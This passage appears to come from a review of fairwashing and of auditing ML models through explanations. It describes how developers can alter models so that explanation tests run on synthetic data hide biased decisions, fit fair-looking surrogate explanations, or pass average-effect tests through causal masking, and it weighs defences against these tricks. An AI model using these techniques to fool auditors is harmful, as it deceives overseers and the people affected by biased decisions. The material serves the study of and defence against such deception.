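Xin and colleagues tested this on about 100,000 French motor insurance records, where the driver's age had a correlation of 0.92 with another feature, and on COMPAS, where the strongest correlation with age was only −0.58. They flattened the plots for age and vehicle value in the first dataset and for age and race in the second. In a simulation where every pair of features had a correlation of just 0.3, the altered model kept 92% of its original predictions. The attack also made a feature with no influence look important.

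This is a clearer case of concealment than the networks of Dimanov and colleagues, because the altered model is designed to give real people the original predictions, except when the classifier mistakes them for made-up people. It uses no gradient penalty but exploits the same weakness, which is that the test examines the model somewhere other than where it makes its decisions.

Plotting a separate curve for every person, instead of only the average, revealed the COMPAS attack. Plotting just the 10th and 90th percentiles mostly didn't, and an attacker might also disguise the individual curves. In an article for managers, Huang and Hooker recommend checking the model's actual outputs for real groups of customers, such as age bands. This avoids the made-up records, but legitimate features could also cause a difference between age bands.

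Other defences try to keep explanations close to real data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proposes discarding the part of an explanation that points away from the data, but estimating that part takes a lot of computation for large image collections. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates an earlier attack on LIME and SHAP and reports that its scoring method always rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones.

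A company can also leave the model unchanged and give a misleading explanation of it. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) fitted simple models to summarise a complex one, while requiring the summaries to look fair. Some summaries had less than half of the original model's measured unfairness but still agreed with over 90% of its decisions on three datasets and over 81% on COMPAS. Comparing the original model's error rates across groups would expose the deception.

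### An average effect of zero

Even a test on real decisions can miss unequal treatment if it averages over people. Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026), in *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence*, call this causal masking. They give the example of a university with two departments that wants as many of its admitted students as possible to graduate. It may treat the departments differently, but it may not use an applicant's group, A or B:

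| Department | Group | Share of applicants | Would graduate | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/15 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | B | 9/15 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | A | 4/15 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | B | 1/15 | 100% | 100% |

Being in group B lowers the chance of admission by 50 points in department 1 and raises it by 100 points in department 2. Two-thirds of the applicants apply to department 1, so the average effect is

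2/3 × (−50) + 1/3 × 100 = 0

The university passes a test of the average effect, even though both departments decide admissions by group. It also benefits from doing so, because five-sixths of the admitted students graduate, compared with at most half if each department treated the groups equally.

This masking can arise without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues prove that when a rule is optimised under a limit on the average effect alone, the best rule almost always treats groups unequally, provided that the groups are spread unevenly across departments or that graduation rates differ between departments within a group. They also simulated parole decisions with COMPAS data, releasing 10% of defendants and minimising reoffending. A test of the average effect took about as long to reject the masked rule as to reject a rule that ignored minority status. Adding a test within each type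 of case eventually led to the masked rule being rejected, but this took more than twice as long as for a rule that used minority status openly.

Gradient penalties partly avoid this problem. They square each person's slope, or take its absolute value, before averaging, so a positive slope for one person can't cancel a negative slope for another. Many of the measures used to check or guide repairs, including the TCAV score, allow this cancellation. Marcinkevičs and colleagues minimise the difference between average outputs, which could be zero even if a network favoured women with one kind of pneumonia and men with another. Splitting patients into smaller groups would help, but a small repair set would leave too few patients in each group.

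Yang and colleagues conclude that regulators should constrain the decision rule instead of auditing its average outputs. That requires access to the model, and the networks of Dimanov and colleagues show that a model's slopes can mislead even an auditor who has access.

### Explanations after an honest repair

Some recent results are more encouraging. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied language models that detect hate speech. Like Dimanov and colleagues, they added a penalty on the importance of words that name a racial, gender or religious group. The main difference was how they chose the penalty's strength. Dimanov and colleagues looked for high accuracy and low apparent importance, while Wang and colleagues chose the setting with the best balance of accuracy and measured fairness on separate validation data.

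With that change, the penalty usually made the models fairer, and it consistently narrowed the gaps between groups in how often the models missed hate speech. A penalty much like the one used to conceal bias can therefore reduce it if the developer selects for fairness directly.

They then tested whether explanations could still reveal the remaining bias in the repaired models. For each comment, they swapped the group word, for example "black" for "white", and measured how much the predicted probability changed. A useful explanation should give the group word more importance in comments where the swap changes the prediction more. In BERT models repaired for race, this relationship remained for occlusion, which removes a word and measures the effect on the output, and for most methods based on the length of a gradient vector. It became much weaker for attention, especially when the penalty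 had targeted attention. Integrated gradients also got worse after gradient-based repairs.

This answers only part of the concern. Wang and colleagues measured correlation, which ignores the overall size of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would leave the correlation unchanged, but it would make every group word look harmless to an auditor who checks whether the scores are large. Explanations could therefore help find the most biased predictions within one model without showing how biased the model is. Wang and colleagues found this limitation when they used explanations to choose the fairest of several models. No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly on a few hundred validation comments.

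Their results also include a genuine attempt to reduce bias that improved one measure and worsened another. Training BERT on extra copies of comments with the group words swapped reduced the average effect of a race swap from 3.2 points to 0.5. But the gap between black and white people in the rate of missed hate speech grew from 10.0 points to 18.5.

Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, tested whether successful debiasing moves an image classifier's attention away from a biased feature. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise smiles in CelebA photographs selected so that neckties, a proxy for gender, correlated with smiling. They then compared heatmaps from before and after several debiasing methods, using a rectangle to mark where a tie would be.

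RR-ClArC, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, removed nearly all of the heatmap's relevance from the rectangle in three of the four combinations of tie and smile. It also generally narrowed the equalized-odds gap on a balanced test set, but somewhat reduced accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning also reduced both the rectangle's relevance and the gap. Adjusting the decision thresholds narrowed the gap without changing the heatmaps, because it doesn't change the network.

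Sztukiewicz and colleagues see a two-way relationship between fairer errors and heatmaps that avoid the tie. Their own threshold result is an exception in one direction, and the networks of Dimanov and colleagues are an exception in the other. The equalized-odds result is the stronger evidence for RR-ClArC because the method's loss contains no measure of fairness. The heatmaps are weaker evidence because they are closer to what the penalty optimises, and relevance that leaves the rectangle could move to a beard or a hairstyle. A developer who knew about this audit could also penalise relevance inside the rectangle. Neither this study nor that of Wang and colleagues tested a model whose developer was trying to deceive the researchers.
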